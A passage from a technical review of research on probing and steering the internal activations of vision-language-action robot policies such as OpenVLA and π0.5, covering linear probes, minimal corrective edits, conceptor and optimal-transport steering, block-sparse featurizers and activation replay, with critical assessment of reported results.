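A linear probe is a linear function trained to predict, from the activations of one layer, a quantity that researchers have already chosen and measured, such as the arm's height. A sparse autoencoder instead finds features that researchers then have to interpret. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) use probes to read a quantity while the robot runs and to correct it.

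### Training a probe

To train a probe, a researcher runs recorded observations through the policy, saves the activations at one layer, and pairs them with the measured value of the quantity. Buurmeijer and colleagues average the activations over all token positions, which gives one vector $x$ per observation. The probe's reading is

$$\hat\xi = w \cdot x + b.$$

Training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ and leaves the policy unchanged. For a continuous quantity such as height, it minimises the squared error of the readings. For the gripper, which is open or closed, it uses cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. A probe has only one weight per coordinate, so it takes much less compute to train than an autoencoder, but it needs labels.

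Some researchers use probes only for monitoring. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) trains them on π0.5 activations. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla use probes for movement direction and gripper state to predict task failures.

Buurmeijer and colleagues take the term "observable" from control theory. A feature is observable at a layer if a single function from a specified class returns the feature's correct value for every input. They restrict the class to linear functions. No real probe is exact, so they measure how accurate it is. For continuous quantities they use $R^2$, the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. A feature may be observable only for part of a rollout, because early activations may not yet show how the robot will grasp an object.

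### Readings from OpenVLA and π0.5

In their ICML abstract, Buurmeijer and colleagues reported that linear probes separated action-relevant features poorly in OpenVLA but read them accurately in π0.5, and they attributed the difference to the models' designs. However, an earlier version of the paper shows that they probed OpenVLA on BridgeData V2, which contains recordings of a real robot, and π0.5 on simulated LIBERO episodes. LIBERO repeats a small number of tidy scenes, so its quantities may be easier to read in any model.

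Buurmeijer and colleagues no longer make that claim in the current version. They now compare OpenVLA, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 across LIBERO, DROID and BridgeData V2, and find readable information both in models that output discrete tokens and in models that use flow matching. π0.5 still has the highest average $R^2$ for continuous quantities on LIBERO and DROID, but accuracy also varies with the dataset and the quantity. The original contrast is therefore weak evidence that discrete action tokens make a policy hard to read.

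Probes generally read the robot's current state more accurately than its next action. This is expected because the camera shows where the arm is, and some policies also receive the arm's position as an input, so a position probe may do little more than recover that input. The policy must compute the next action itself, and in a flow-matching model the action also depends on random noise that the backbone never receives.

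### The smallest change that corrects a reading

Suppose that the reading is too low and we want to add a vector $u$ to the activation so that the reading reaches a target. Because the probe is linear, $u$ has to satisfy

$$w \cdot u = c, \qquad c = \text{target} - \hat\xi.$$

Many vectors satisfy this. To find the shortest, split $u$ into a part along $w$ and a part $r$ at right angles to it, so that $u = a\,w + r$. Then $w \cdot u = a \lVert w \rVert^2$, which means that $a$ must equal $c / \lVert w \rVert^2$ whatever $r$ is. The squared length of $u$ is $a^2 \lVert w \rVert^2 + \lVert r \rVert^2$, so the shortest solution has $r = 0$:

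$$u = \big(\text{target} - \hat\xi\big)\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}.$$

For example, take the weights $w = (3, 4)$, an offset of zero and the activation $x = (2, -1)$. The reading is $3 \times 2 + 4 \times (-1) = 2$. If the target is 12, the reading has to rise by 10. Since $\lVert w \rVert^2 = 25$, the shift is $\tfrac{10}{25}(3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6)$. The new activation is $(3.2, 0.6)$, and its reading is $9.6 + 2.4 = 12$. This shift has length 2, while changing only the second coordinate would require a shift of 2.5 and changing only the first would require about 3.3.

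In practice, Buurmeijer and colleagues set a range instead of a single target. The formula moves a reading below the range up to the lower end, and a reading above it down to the upper end. They add nothing when the reading is already inside the range, whereas Häon and colleagues used a constant override.

The probe reads an average over token positions, but the edit has to change the positions themselves. Buurmeijer and colleagues add the same $u$ to every position, and they prove that this is the smallest edit, measured by the sum of squared changes, that shifts the average by $u$. For example, if two positions hold one number each, adding 1 to both raises the average by 1, and the squared changes sum to 2. Adding 2 to only one position raises the average by the same amount, but the sum is 4. The smallest edit may not be the least disruptive, though, because if only a few positions carry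 the quantity, the edit changes all the others for no benefit.

Buurmeijer and colleagues call a feature controllable to a range at a layer if a single editing function brings the robot's behaviour into that range for every input. Their formula guarantees only that the probe's reading at the edited layer falls in the range. They plot the edited readings at layer 9, which all lie inside the range because the formula puts them there. The arm could still be at the wrong height, and the correction would not respond because it depends only on the reading. The controllers by Babu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the arm's actual height or speed.

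### Corrections in simulation and on a robot

Buurmeijer and colleagues first edited one layer at a time at a fixed strength. In π0.5, the commanded gripper movement and yaw (rotation about the vertical axis) changed smoothly as they increased the strength. In OpenVLA, the gripper command followed the strength less cleanly, and yaw didn't follow it reliably. Edits to later layers had less effect, which they attribute to activation vectors growing longer, so that a fixed shift changes them proportionally less. In π0.5, late edits also reach the action expert through fewer layers, which may weaken them further.

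In simulated rollouts described in the earlier version of the paper, Buurmeijer and colleagues ran π0.5 on the ten tasks of the LIBERO Spatial suite. They compared the correction with two alternatives, making no edit and putting a request in the prompt, and ran each method ten times per task.

| Quantity | Required range | Effect of the correction | Task success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gripper | open, or closed | almost always in range | above 90% |
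| Height | above, or below, the starting height for 15 steps | almost always in range | modest drop |
| Speed | above, or below, the median training speed for 25 steps | slowing reliable, speeding up less so | almost unchanged |

The correction worked both ways for the gripper and for height. This is fairly good evidence that the probe's direction matters, because an edit that merely disrupted the network would be unlikely to both raise and lower the arm on request. Speeding up the robot was difficult, as Häon and colleagues also found on the UR5. Buurmeijer and colleagues suggest that the training data contain too few fast movements.

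The small effect on task success is harder to interpret. Buurmeijer and colleagues limited height and speed only at the start of each rollout, and they kept the height limit short so that the robot could still finish the task. The trials don't show what would happen if the arm had to stay low while carrying an object all the way to a basket. With 100 rollouts per condition and a success rate near 90%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, so a small drop in success could go unnoticed.

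The current version adds trials on DROID hardware, where π0.5 stayed within the required limits more often and retained its task performance. Grant and colleagues say the edits in these trials changed the robot's grasp and its choice of object. The probe and correction together add about 1% to the computing time.

Buurmeijer and colleagues also point out that one correction can make the next one less accurate. The probe is reliable only on inputs like those in its training data, so if a correction moves the arm somewhere unfamiliar, the next reading may be wrong, and the next correction may then be the wrong size.

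### Probing OpenVLA for changes in the scene

In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) used probes to look for a world model, meaning information about how the scene will change. OpenVLA is trained only to imitate recorded actions, not to predict these changes.

They used 400 LIBERO episodes with 66,931 steps. For each step $t$, they averaged the vectors of the image patches into one embedding $e_t$. The probe receives the activation from a layer of the language model at step $t$ and predicts the change in the embedding over the next $K$ steps:

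$$\Delta e = e_{t+K} - e_t.$$

They chose the change because one image looks much like the next. A probe asked for $e_{t+1}$ itself could do well by copying $e_t$.

The main baseline is a probe that predicts the same thing from $e_t$, the picture before the language model has processed it. If the activations give better predictions, the language model has made information about the coming change easier to read. Molinari and colleagues tested linear probes and small two-layer networks at layers 7, 15, 22 and 30. The table shows $R^2$ on test data for the best probe that received activations.

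| Suite | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 10 | K = 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Goal | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Object | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Spatial | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

These probes beat the baseline in all 16 cases, mostly by a clear margin. Prediction was worst over a single step, where most of the change in the embedding is noise. The early and middle layers gave the best results. Linear probes scored higher than the two-layer networks in 42 of 48 comparisons, but the difference was clear at the 95% level in only 13. Molinari and colleagues acknowledge that 400 episodes may have been too few for the larger probes.

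As a further check, they retrained the probes on randomly shuffled labels. All 123 probes with a positive $R^2$ did better on the real labels. This rules out the possibility that activations and scene changes are unrelated, but some relationship was expected. LIBERO episodes are repetitive, and when the gripper is open just above a bowl, it nearly always descends and grasps within the next second. A probe can learn that pattern from activations that describe the present scene well.

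The embedding baseline should account for such regularities, but averaging the patch vectors before the language model processes them weakens it by discarding much of the information about where things are. Attention in the language model then moves information between patches, so an average taken at layer 15 may preserve more of the layout. The activation probes could therefore outperform the baseline because their input describes the current scene better, even if OpenVLA makes no internal prediction. In 12 of the 16 cases, the best probe also received $e_t$ alongside the activation, so it had all of the baseline's information.

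Molinari and colleagues' results support the claim that a linear function can partly predict the next changes in the picture from information in OpenVLA's layers. They conclude that OpenVLA has an implicit world model, which goes further than these results.

### Whether the policy uses what a probe reads

Suppose an activation stores the arm's target height in two coordinates, but the later layers use only the first. A probe that reads the second coordinate is perfectly accurate. Correcting the activation along that probe's direction can set the reading to any value, but it doesn't change the arm's motion.

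Molinari and colleagues did not edit any activations, and they say that their averaging made such interventions impossible. Their comparison of OpenVLA versions gives some reason to doubt that the policy uses the information. An early checkpoint showed little sign of a world model, which fits the idea that it develops with training. But the versions fine-tuned on LIBERO also gave weaker evidence of one than the general model. Fine-tuning is meant to improve the policy on these tasks, so if good actions depended on this information, one might expect fine-tuning to strengthen it. However, fine-tuning could also have stored the information in a form that is harder for a linear probe to read. Probe accuracy and behavior also diverged in *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026), where probes identified the object named in the instruction almost perfectly in policies that often failed to go to it.

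One way to test for use is to delete what the probe reads and see whether the actions change. Grant and colleagues' method does this by projecting out the probe's direction:

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

In the earlier example, this changes $(2, -1)$ to $(1.76, -1.32)$, which gives a probe reading of zero. If the edit changes the robot's actions more than a random edit of the same size does, the policy probably depends on that direction. If it doesn't, the result is as ambiguous as it was for autoencoder features.

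Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested reading and control on the same quantities. They used OpenVLA-OFT on one LIBERO task, in which the robot puts two mugs on two plates. At 404 moments they ran 32 action chunks in the simulator and recorded where the mugs went. Their probe takes the last-layer activation and a candidate chunk, and predicts how far each mug will move. It reached an $R^2$ of 0.90 to 0.98 on new episodes. A simpler probe, in which a chunk has the same effect in every situation, reached 0.80 to 0.95. The advantage makes sense, because raising the gripper lifts a mug only if the gripper is holding it.

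This is a better test than predicting the next images, because the probe receives the action instead of having to infer it. It still can't establish that OpenVLA-OFT predicts the consequences of its actions. The activation might encode only that the gripper is holding the mug, and the probe might learn from its own training data that a held mug rises with the gripper.

Jeong and colleagues then moved the activation the same distance along different directions and ran each resulting chunk. The static direction comes from an ordinary probe for the quantity's current value. For the head-aware direction, they calculated how a small change in the activation alters the chunk, then used their probe to predict how the altered chunk would change the quantity. The table shows the median difference in the quantity, in millimetres, between a push along each direction and an equal push the opposite way.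 A positive number means the quantity moved as intended.

| Quantity | Static | Head-aware | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gripper height | −4.2 | +9.8 | +0.6 |
| Height of the white mug | −2.2 | +12.9 | −0.6 |
| Closeness of the white mug to its plate | −11.3 | +11.9 | −1.8 |
| Closeness of the other mug to its plate | +3.5 | +12.2 | −0.2 |

The static direction often moved the quantity the wrong way, even though static probes read the mugs' current heights with an $R^2$ of about 0.96. The head-aware direction raised the quantity steadily in 138 of 140 tested states and nearly matched the best direction calculated from the simulator.

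A policy that corrects its own position could produce the wrong sign. Suppose the arm is at height 10, should reach 14, and covers half of the remaining distance with each chunk. Without an edit, it rises by 2, to 12. If an edit raises the policy's internal value for the current height from 10 to 12, the arm rises by only 1, to 11. Jeong and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it suggests that a probe for the coming movement is safer for steering than a probe for the current position.

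Buurmeijer and colleagues controlled height in π0.5 by moving activations along a probe's weights, so the static method doesn't always fail. Jeong and colleagues used a different model and edited its last layer, directly before the small network that outputs the movements, whereas an edit in the π0.5 backbone passes through the action expert before it affects the movements.

In a continuous 2.4-second run, Jeong and colleagues recalculated the head-aware edit each time OpenVLA-OFT produced a new chunk. The gripper ended 11.8 centimetres from the white mug without an edit, 9 centimetres away with an edit towards it, and 20 centimetres away with an edit in the opposite direction. An edit towards the other mug brought the gripper 2.8 centimetres closer to that mug than without an edit, but the robot still moved towards the white one first.

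## Steering with subspaces and distributions

The corrections by Buurmeijer and colleagues move an activation along one direction, which comes from a trained probe. A researcher can get a direction without a probe by recording activations in two sets of rollouts, averaging each set and subtracting:

$$v = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}.$$

The two sets of activations might come from successful and failed rollouts, or from fast and slow ones. If the activations from successful rollouts cluster around $(4, 1)$ and those from failed rollouts around $(1, 1)$, then $v = (3, 0)$, and adding $v$ moves a typical activation from a failed rollout to where the successful ones are.

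This mean-difference steering can work well. Makowski and colleagues used it to switch AwareVLN, a navigation model, from acting to reasoning. The mean vector had the intended effect in 20 to 100% of cases, depending on the setting, compared with at most 3% for random vectors. In physical trials, success rose from 37.2% to 74.4%. However, an operator applied the edit only after the robot had failed, so the higher figure includes a second attempt. The researchers did not compare this with letting the robot try again without the edit.

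Steering with the difference in means, $v$, fails when successful and failed rollouts differ but have the same average activation. Suppose the first number in an activation represents the side from which the gripper approaches a mug, and the second represents the tilt of the wrist. In successful rollouts, the gripper commits to a side, so the first number is 3 or −3, and the wrist stays almost level, so the second is 1/3 or −1/3. In failed rollouts, the gripper hovers in the middle (1/3 or −1/3) with a tilted wrist (3 or −3). The two sets are easy to tell apart, but if each sign is equally common, both average to $(0, 0)$, so $v$ is zero and the edit does nothing.

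Curved regions cause a different problem. Suppose an activation's angle represents the arm's heading and its length represents speed, with slow activations on a circle of radius 1 and fast ones on a circle of radius 3. The averages are equal again, and no other fixed shift works either. Adding $(2, 0)$ turns the slow activation $(1, 0)$ into the fast one $(3, 0)$, but it turns $(-1, 0)$ into $(1, 0)$, which is just as slow and has the opposite heading.

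### Conceptors

Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, multiply the activation by a matrix instead of adding a vector. The matrix is built from conceptors, which Herbert Jaeger introduced in 2014 for recurrent neural networks. To build one, take the activations from successful rollouts, subtract their mean, and compute their covariance matrix $R$. The conceptor is

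$$C = R\,\big(R + a^{-2} I\big)^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $a$, the aperture, controls how much passes through. Along a direction in which the activations have variance $\lambda$, the conceptor multiplies by

$$\mu = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + a^{-2}}.$$

With $a = 1$, a variance of 9 gives a factor of 0.9 and a variance of 1/9 gives 0.1. Directions in which the successful activations vary widely stay almost unchanged, while those in which they hardly vary shrink towards zero.

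A second conceptor, $C_f$, describes the failed rollouts in the same way. COAST combines the two with a soft version of "success and not failure":

$$C_{\text{steer}} = \big(C_s^{-1} + (I - C_f)^{-1} - I\big)^{-1}.$$

In the mug example, the success conceptor has a factor of 0.9 for the side of approach and 0.1 for tilt, and the failure conceptor has the reverse. The combined factors are 0.82 for side and 0.05 for tilt. If both sets vary widely along a direction, so that each conceptor has a factor of 0.9 for it, the combined factor is only 0.10, because that direction doesn't distinguish success from failure.

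Using $C_{\text{steer}}$ directly would erase most of the activation, so Miao and colleagues mix it with the identity:

$$h' = \big[(1-\beta)\,I + \beta\, C_{\text{steer}}\big]\, h.$$

Their best settings mostly used $\beta = 0.1$ or $0.3$. With $\beta = 0.3$, the activation $(1, 2)$ becomes about $(0.95, 1.43)$, which keeps the side of approach and reduces the tilt.

They edit the residual stream of the action expert at a single layer, usually layer 11 of 18 in π0.5. They fit the conceptors on activations averaged over the action positions, then apply each conceptor matrix to every position during denoising. π0-FAST has no action expert, so they edit its last activation before the vocabulary scores. A global version uses one matrix for all denoising steps, and a per-step version uses a separate matrix for each.

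The formula moves activations towards the success region less directly than Miao and colleagues' description suggests. It subtracts each set's own mean, which discards the information that mean-difference steering uses. If failed and successful activations had the same spread but different means, the two conceptors would be identical. The edit also can't add a signal that the activation lacks, since every scaling factor lies between $1-\beta$ and 1. Miao and colleagues found that $C_{\text{steer}}$ retains roughly 1% of the dimensions, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the edit shrinks nearly everything else by about 10%. Later layers rescale the stream before using it, so in practice the edit probably amplifies the few directions that COAST spares, along with whatever the later layers add.

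### How much COAST improved success

COAST needs a policy that sometimes fails. On LIBERO and MetaWorld, a benchmark of tabletop tasks, Miao and colleagues therefore used early checkpoints of π0.5, saved after 2,000 and 5,000 of 30,000 training steps. On RoboCasa, which randomises whole kitchens, the fully trained policies failed often enough to use as they were. The table shows average success rates in percent. Diffusion Policy, in the last row, is not a VLA.

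| Policy and benchmark | No edit | Mean difference | Sparse autoencoder | COAST, global | COAST, per-step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5, LIBERO Long | 43 | 47 | 60 | 76 | 80 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO Long (nine tasks) | 62 | 71 | 76 | 84 | 84 |
| π0.5, MetaWorld (ten tasks) | 69 | 79 | 77 | 94 | 94 |
| π0-FAST, MetaWorld (ten tasks) | 71 | 71 | 79 | 82 | 79 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40 | 42 | 49 | 55 | 55 |
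| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59 | 62 | 69 | 75 | 71 |
| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 32 | 36 | 42 | 45 | 46 |

Fine-tuning π0.5 on its own successful rollouts lowered success on all three benchmarks. The best control, a conceptor with the same factors but random directions, lowered success by 2 points for GR00T and 3 for π0.5 on 26 MetaWorld tasks, while COAST raised it by 16 and 22. COAST's gains therefore depend on which directions the edit preserves, not just on shrinking most of the activation.

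The evidence that failed rollouts help is less consistent. With the success conceptor alone, π0.5 scored only 63% on LIBERO and 81% on MetaWorld. But on RoboCasa, π0.5 scored 56% and GR00T scored 73%, about the same as with the full method.

These reported gains are probably larger than the real ones. Miao and colleagues say they chose the settings on 15 rollouts per task and measured success on 30 new ones. But every COAST success rate for π0.5 on LIBERO is a multiple of 1/15, and the unedited rates match the success counts in the 15 fitting rollouts, which suggests that the reported rates don't come from 30 new rollouts. Several of their tables also give the best result from a sweep of settings. If an edit had no effect and the true success rate were 43%, the best of nine settings with 15 rollouts each would still look about 19 points better than no edit. Luck is unlikely to explain the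 whole gain, though, because COAST outperformed random conceptors whose results were also the best of a sweep.

The mean-difference baseline was also weak. Miao and colleagues scaled the vector to length 1 and multiplied it by at most 1, however far apart the two averages were. For an activation of length 50, that edit would move it by at most 2% of its length, whereas COAST at $\beta = 0.1$ could move it by up to 10%. *RoboIRS* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) moved activations by 3 to 20% of their length along a single direction. The success rate of a fully trained π0.5 then rose from 44.4% to 66.2% on 15 LIBERO tasks with altered layouts or backgrounds, over 150 rollouts per task. The COAST results therefore don't establish that a single direction is insufficient for steering.

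On a physical DROID arm, COAST raised π0.5's success rate by an average of about 40 percentage points over three tasks, with 15 trials per task. With an edit fitted to just one successful rollout, the policy closed a microwave in 7 of 15 trials (46%, with a confidence interval from about 25 to 70%).

### Moving activations from one distribution to another

Khayatan, Meziane and colleagues (2026), in *DiMaS*, wanted to change how a robot moves while still having it complete the task. They recorded activations in the second-to-last layer of the action expert and paired each one with the speed of the movement the policy outputs at that position. The activations paired with the slowest quarter of movements formed one set, and those paired with the fastest quarter formed another. They learned a map from the slow set to the fast set to speed the robot up, and a map in the other direction to slow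 it down.

The map comes from optimal transport, which matches two sets of points at the lowest total cost. Write $z_i^-$ for the slow activations, $z_j^+$ for the fast ones, and $\gamma_{ij}$ for the share of point $i$ that goes to point $j$. The method minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij}\, \lVert z_i^- - z_j^+ \rVert^2,$$

under the condition that every slow point sends out its full share and every fast point receives its own. In the example with circles, the cheapest plan sends $(1, 0)$ to $(3, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ to $(-3, 0)$, at a cost of 4 each. Swapping the destinations would cost 16 each. Every activation moves straight outward, so speed changes and heading doesn't, which no fixed shift could achieve.

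While the policy runs, a linear classifier checks whether the current activation $h$ already looks fast. If it does, nothing happens. Otherwise DiMaS finds the nearest recorded slow activation, $P(h)$, looks up where the map $T$ sends it, and moves $h$ part of the way there:

$$h' = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\, T\big(P(h)\big).$$

It repeats this at every denoising step, with a separate map for each.

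In LIBERO simulations, DiMaS changed speed in both directions on π0.5 and SmolVLA. On π0.5 it also changed vertical displacement, which Khayatan and colleagues measure as the total distance the gripper travels up and down, so an arm that bobs in place scores high without gaining height. Slowing down and reducing vertical travel worked more reliably than speeding up or increasing it, much as in the earlier experiments with neurons and probes. Khayatan and colleagues suggest that these edits reinforce the policy's existing tendency to slow down and descend when it grasps or places an object.

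Slowing π0.5 on the Long suite reduced success only slightly, from 96% to 90%. Reducing vertical travel hurt performance more. In the Object suite, the gripper sometimes stayed too low to lift an object into the basket.

They also tested whether the maps transfer to other tasks. A map learned from several tasks worked more consistently than one learned from a single task, and it still slowed the arm on tasks left out of its training data. Transfer from another suite to Goal, whose tasks are the most varied, was weaker. For π0.5, the average speed fell, but the drop was not significant at their threshold of 0.01 ($p = 0.032$).

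Khayatan and colleagues use $\alpha = 0.5$ because success falls sharply as $\alpha$ approaches 1. But transport is meant to move activations to where the policy's own activations lie during fast movement, and moving halfway leaves them between the two sets. The full move may fail because the destination was recorded at another moment, perhaps in another task, and contains details about the gripper or target that don't fit the current scene.

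### Whether fixed directions fall short

Khayatan and colleagues conclude that speed is "linearly decodable but not linearly steerable". In SmolVLA, a linear classifier separated fast from slow activations with nearly 100% accuracy at late denoising steps, compared with at most 87% in the backbone. But the fast and slow labels come from the output movement, which the activations almost contain by those late steps. When they shifted fast activations along the classifier's direction, the resulting distribution never took the shape of the slow one. This is good evidence that the two distributions differ by more than a shift, but it doesn't show that linear steering fails, because a robot can slow down without the shapes matching.

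The behavioural comparison is harder to interpret. Single-direction edits often left speed unchanged, and the "faster" and "slower" edits sometimes changed it in the same direction. However, the mean-difference baseline edited the backbone, while DiMaS edited the action expert. A regression baseline also edited the expert, but used the smallest shift that would bring the predicted speed to its target, and in the plots a shift of roughly that size barely moves the activations. Location also matters a lot for DiMaS, whose "slower" edit made the robot faster when applied at layers 3 to 9 of the π0.5 expert.

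A mean-difference edit of equal size at the same late layer would test the claim directly, but nobody has reported one. Jeong and colleagues' head-aware edits moved mugs and the gripper as intended in OpenVLA-OFT, so a single direction can be enough if it accounts for how the activation affects the movement. They recalculated that direction for each situation, which isn't possible with a fixed vector.

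### Features with several coordinates

Block-sparse featurizers would represent the arm's heading as one feature with several coordinates, whereas a sparse autoencoder might split it among overlapping features. Fel, Kowal and Byun introduced these featurizers for vision models, using the example of the concept of a tree, which varies in size, species and leaf colour.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* applies the method to VLAs. The reconstruction of an activation is

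$$\hat x = \sum_g z_g D_g,$$

where $z_g$ is now a short list of $b$ numbers and $D_g$ holds $b$ directions. With $b = 1$ this is an ordinary sparse autoencoder. With $b = 2$, a heading of 30 degrees at strength 2 could have the code $(1.73, 1)$. The length of the code shows how strongly the feature is present, and its position shows which heading it is.

The encoder keeps all the numbers in the $k$ blocks with the longest codes and sets the rest to zero. For example, if $k = 1$ and the codes are $(3, 4)$ and $(4.5, 0)$, it keeps the first, whose length is 5, even though the second contains the largest single number. Training is otherwise similar to that of a sparse autoencoder, with squared reconstruction error as the loss.

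A second version, called Fisher-weighted, changes that loss to penalise an error $e$ mainly by how much it would alter the probability of the policy's actions. It uses $e \hat F e^{\top}$, where $\hat F$ is an average built from gradients of the action probabilities. An error in a direction that doesn't affect the action adds little to the loss, which addresses the problem of accurate reconstructions stopping a robot. In MolmoAct2, an open VLA, this version explained less variance but preserved the action probabilities better.

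The main featurizers had 21 active blocks of three coordinates each, and the comparison autoencoders had 63 active features, so both used 63 numbers per activation. They trained on about 52 million activations, about 100 times as many as Grant and colleagues used for each autoencoder. These activations came from 45,344 DROID episodes and were not averaged over positions. One block in π0.5 follows the gripper's position in space, although the policy's input contains only joint angles. Another block, in MolmoAct2, combines the gripper's opening with the side of the gripper that is in view, while the matching autoencoder splits these into two features.

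To test control, the researchers put two objects at opposite ends of a table and told MolmoAct2 to pick up one. They searched for the smallest set of features that, when edited, redirected the first predicted movements to the other object, then tested that set under new conditions. The results table compares the effect of editing these features with the effect of replacing the whole activation at the same site.

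| Where the edit acts | Blocks needed | Effect recovered | Autoencoder features needed | Effect recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noun in the instruction, layer 3 | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Image patches, layer 7 | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Last position before the action, layer 23 | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

Blocks look more compact here partly because each is counted once but has three coordinates. The image edit takes about 61 coordinates with blocks and 36 with the autoencoder, which also works better on new conditions.

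The advantage is clearer in complete attempts. For three pairs of objects, the researchers replaced the noun's features with those of the other object's noun throughout 60 attempts to put the named object in a basket. With blocks, the robot went for the other object every time and put it in the basket in 56 attempts. With autoencoder features, it went for the other object in 53 attempts and put it in the basket in 45. Rewording the instruction would be an easier way to get the same result, but the edit tests whether the chosen features contain the object's identity.

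All of these tests switched between two objects. None made gradual changes within a block, for instance to shift the target by three centimetres, though several coordinates should allow this finer control.

### Choosing training data with a feature

The same paper uses one block to find out which recordings teach a robot to recover from a missed grasp. The block, in layer 9 of π0.5, was active in 56 of 81 recovery moments that the researchers had labelled and in none of 25 successful grasps. They found stretches of strong activity in this block in 6.5% of DROID episodes. Then they fine-tuned π0.5 again, ignoring the loss on any action chunk that overlapped such a stretch, which removed 1.38% of the action data. They did not edit any activations when running the new policy.

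An experimenter closed the gripper just before a grasp to provoke a recovery, then timed how long the robot took to reopen it. Separate trials without interference measured ordinary success.

| How they chose the data to mask | Time to reopen (s) | Success without interference (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No masking | 3.13 | 90 |
| Random stretches | 4.34 | 100 |
| Difference of means | 5.01 | 65 |
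| Nearest neighbours | 3.45 | 100 |
| Influence estimates | 5.74 | 100 |
| Block feature | 12.93 | 100 |

Masking the stretches selected with the block feature made reopening take about four times as long. (The paper's text gives a rise from 1.89 to 14.25 seconds, which doesn't match its table.) Masking a similar amount of data chosen in other ways had a much smaller effect, so this is fairly strong evidence that the model learns the recovery from the selected stretches.

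The experiment is weaker evidence that the feature needed several dimensions. The difference-of-means method averaged all positions in a frame, while the block feature was computed separately at each position, and the researchers didn't try selecting data with ordinary autoencoder features. The experiment also made the robot worse at recovering. Giving the same stretches more weight in training might improve recovery, but the researchers don't report testing this.

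### Data, computation and hardware

| | COAST | DiMaS | Block-sparse featurizers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examples | 15 rollouts per task, labelled by success | 50 episodes for one suite, sorted by the output movement | 52 million activations, mostly unlabelled |
| Preparation | seconds per task | 85 minutes for one suite | ten passes over the data on one H200 processor |
| Added time | 31 ms on a 127 ms call | at most 6.2 ms per control step | no figure for steering; none after data masking |
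| What changed | task success | speed, vertical travel | target object, recovery from a missed grasp |
| Physical robot | three tasks | none | retrained policies |

The times in the table measure different things. COAST's matrix multiplication takes less than 1% of a call, and the software that intercepts the activation accounts for nearly all of COAST's 31 milliseconds. Adding a simple vector in the same way took just as long. The DiMaS time covers only the method's own calculations.

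COAST takes the least effort to set up for a single task, but someone has to label each rollout as a success or failure, and the policy has to succeed at least occasionally. DiMaS can label its own data because it calculates speed from the policy's output. Block-sparse featurizers take far more effort to set up, but one dictionary can then be used for many concepts.

### Why the policy failed in the first place

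The conference abstract of *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* attributes the failures of current VLAs to an inability to retrieve knowledge during action generation, rather than to missing knowledge. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the network must already be capable of whatever the edited policy does. Miao and colleagues also tried suppressing only the failure directions on four MetaWorld tasks that π0-FAST never completed, which left no successful examples to learn from. Success rose to 38%, 12% and 6% on three of them, though 12% and 6% represent only two successes and one success in 16 rollouts.

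But an edit can raise success without fixing the cause of failure. If a policy misjudges how far away a mug is and knocks it over, slowing the arm might make the collision gentler and give the policy time to correct its approach using later images. Success would rise even though the distance estimate was as bad as before. COAST's early checkpoints had completed less than a fifth of their training, so their gains might come from damping variable, half-learned signals, which could help with many kinds of failure. The gains for fully trained policies on RoboCasa were smaller, at about 15 points, which fits this explanation, although those tasks are also harder.

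A failed rollout continues after the mistake, so many of its activations are recorded after the arm has dropped the object or got stuck. COAST pools all of them, so its failure conceptor may describe what follows the mistake more than what caused it. Lei and colleagues reduce this problem by labelling a failed rollout as failing only from the moment the gripper leaves the region that successful rollouts pass through. Because pushing away from failure may not help, they try one sign and switch to the opposite if success falls steadily as the edit gets stronger. They also warn that a direction can predict the outcome without controlling it.

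Pooling also discards timing. In *SteerAct*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a feature can have the same average in successful and failed rollouts but rise and fall at different moments. They edit one autoencoder feature, and only when its recent history resembles that of failed rollouts. They report higher success than COAST with π0.5.

Miao and colleagues' strongest argument for a shared cause is that a conceptor fitted on one task can help on another, and tends to help more when the two tasks' failure conceptors overlap more. The correlation between overlap and gain was 0.30 on LIBERO and 0.49 on RoboCasa. However, some of the reported gains are impossible. On the task with soup and cream cheese, π0.5 succeeded 80% of the time without an edit, so the reported 67-point gain from another task's conceptor would raise its success rate to 147%.

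A more direct test would push the activations of a successful rollout towards those of a failed one. If the subspace contains the cause of the failure, this should produce the same mistake at the same stage of the task. Miao and colleagues mention that their operator could steer towards failure, but only as a misuse risk, and they report no such experiment.

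## Replaying one task's activations during another task

When a robot picks up a cup, its policy might represent the goal and use the camera to find the cup, or it might represent a path to where the cup stood in the demonstrations. Steering a single feature can't easily show which one the policy represents. In most training sets the cup is in nearly the same place every time, so a feature that is active whenever the robot reaches for the cup is consistent with both.

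Grant and colleagues try to determine whether a policy's activations represent a goal or a path by using activation injection, which overwrites the activations with ones recorded in another episode. If the activations from task A represent a goal, a robot given them during task B should go to wherever A's object is now, but if they represent a path, it should repeat A's movements whatever the scene contains. The robots mostly repeated A's movements, and Grant and colleagues conclude that policies learn a "coordinate-bound motor program", a movement tied to fixed positions in the workspace.

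### Overwriting the last layers of the action expert

The researchers run task A successfully and save the output of chosen layers at every step. Then they start task B, with B's scene and B's instruction. At each step $t$ they replace the live activation at layer $\ell$ with the saved one,

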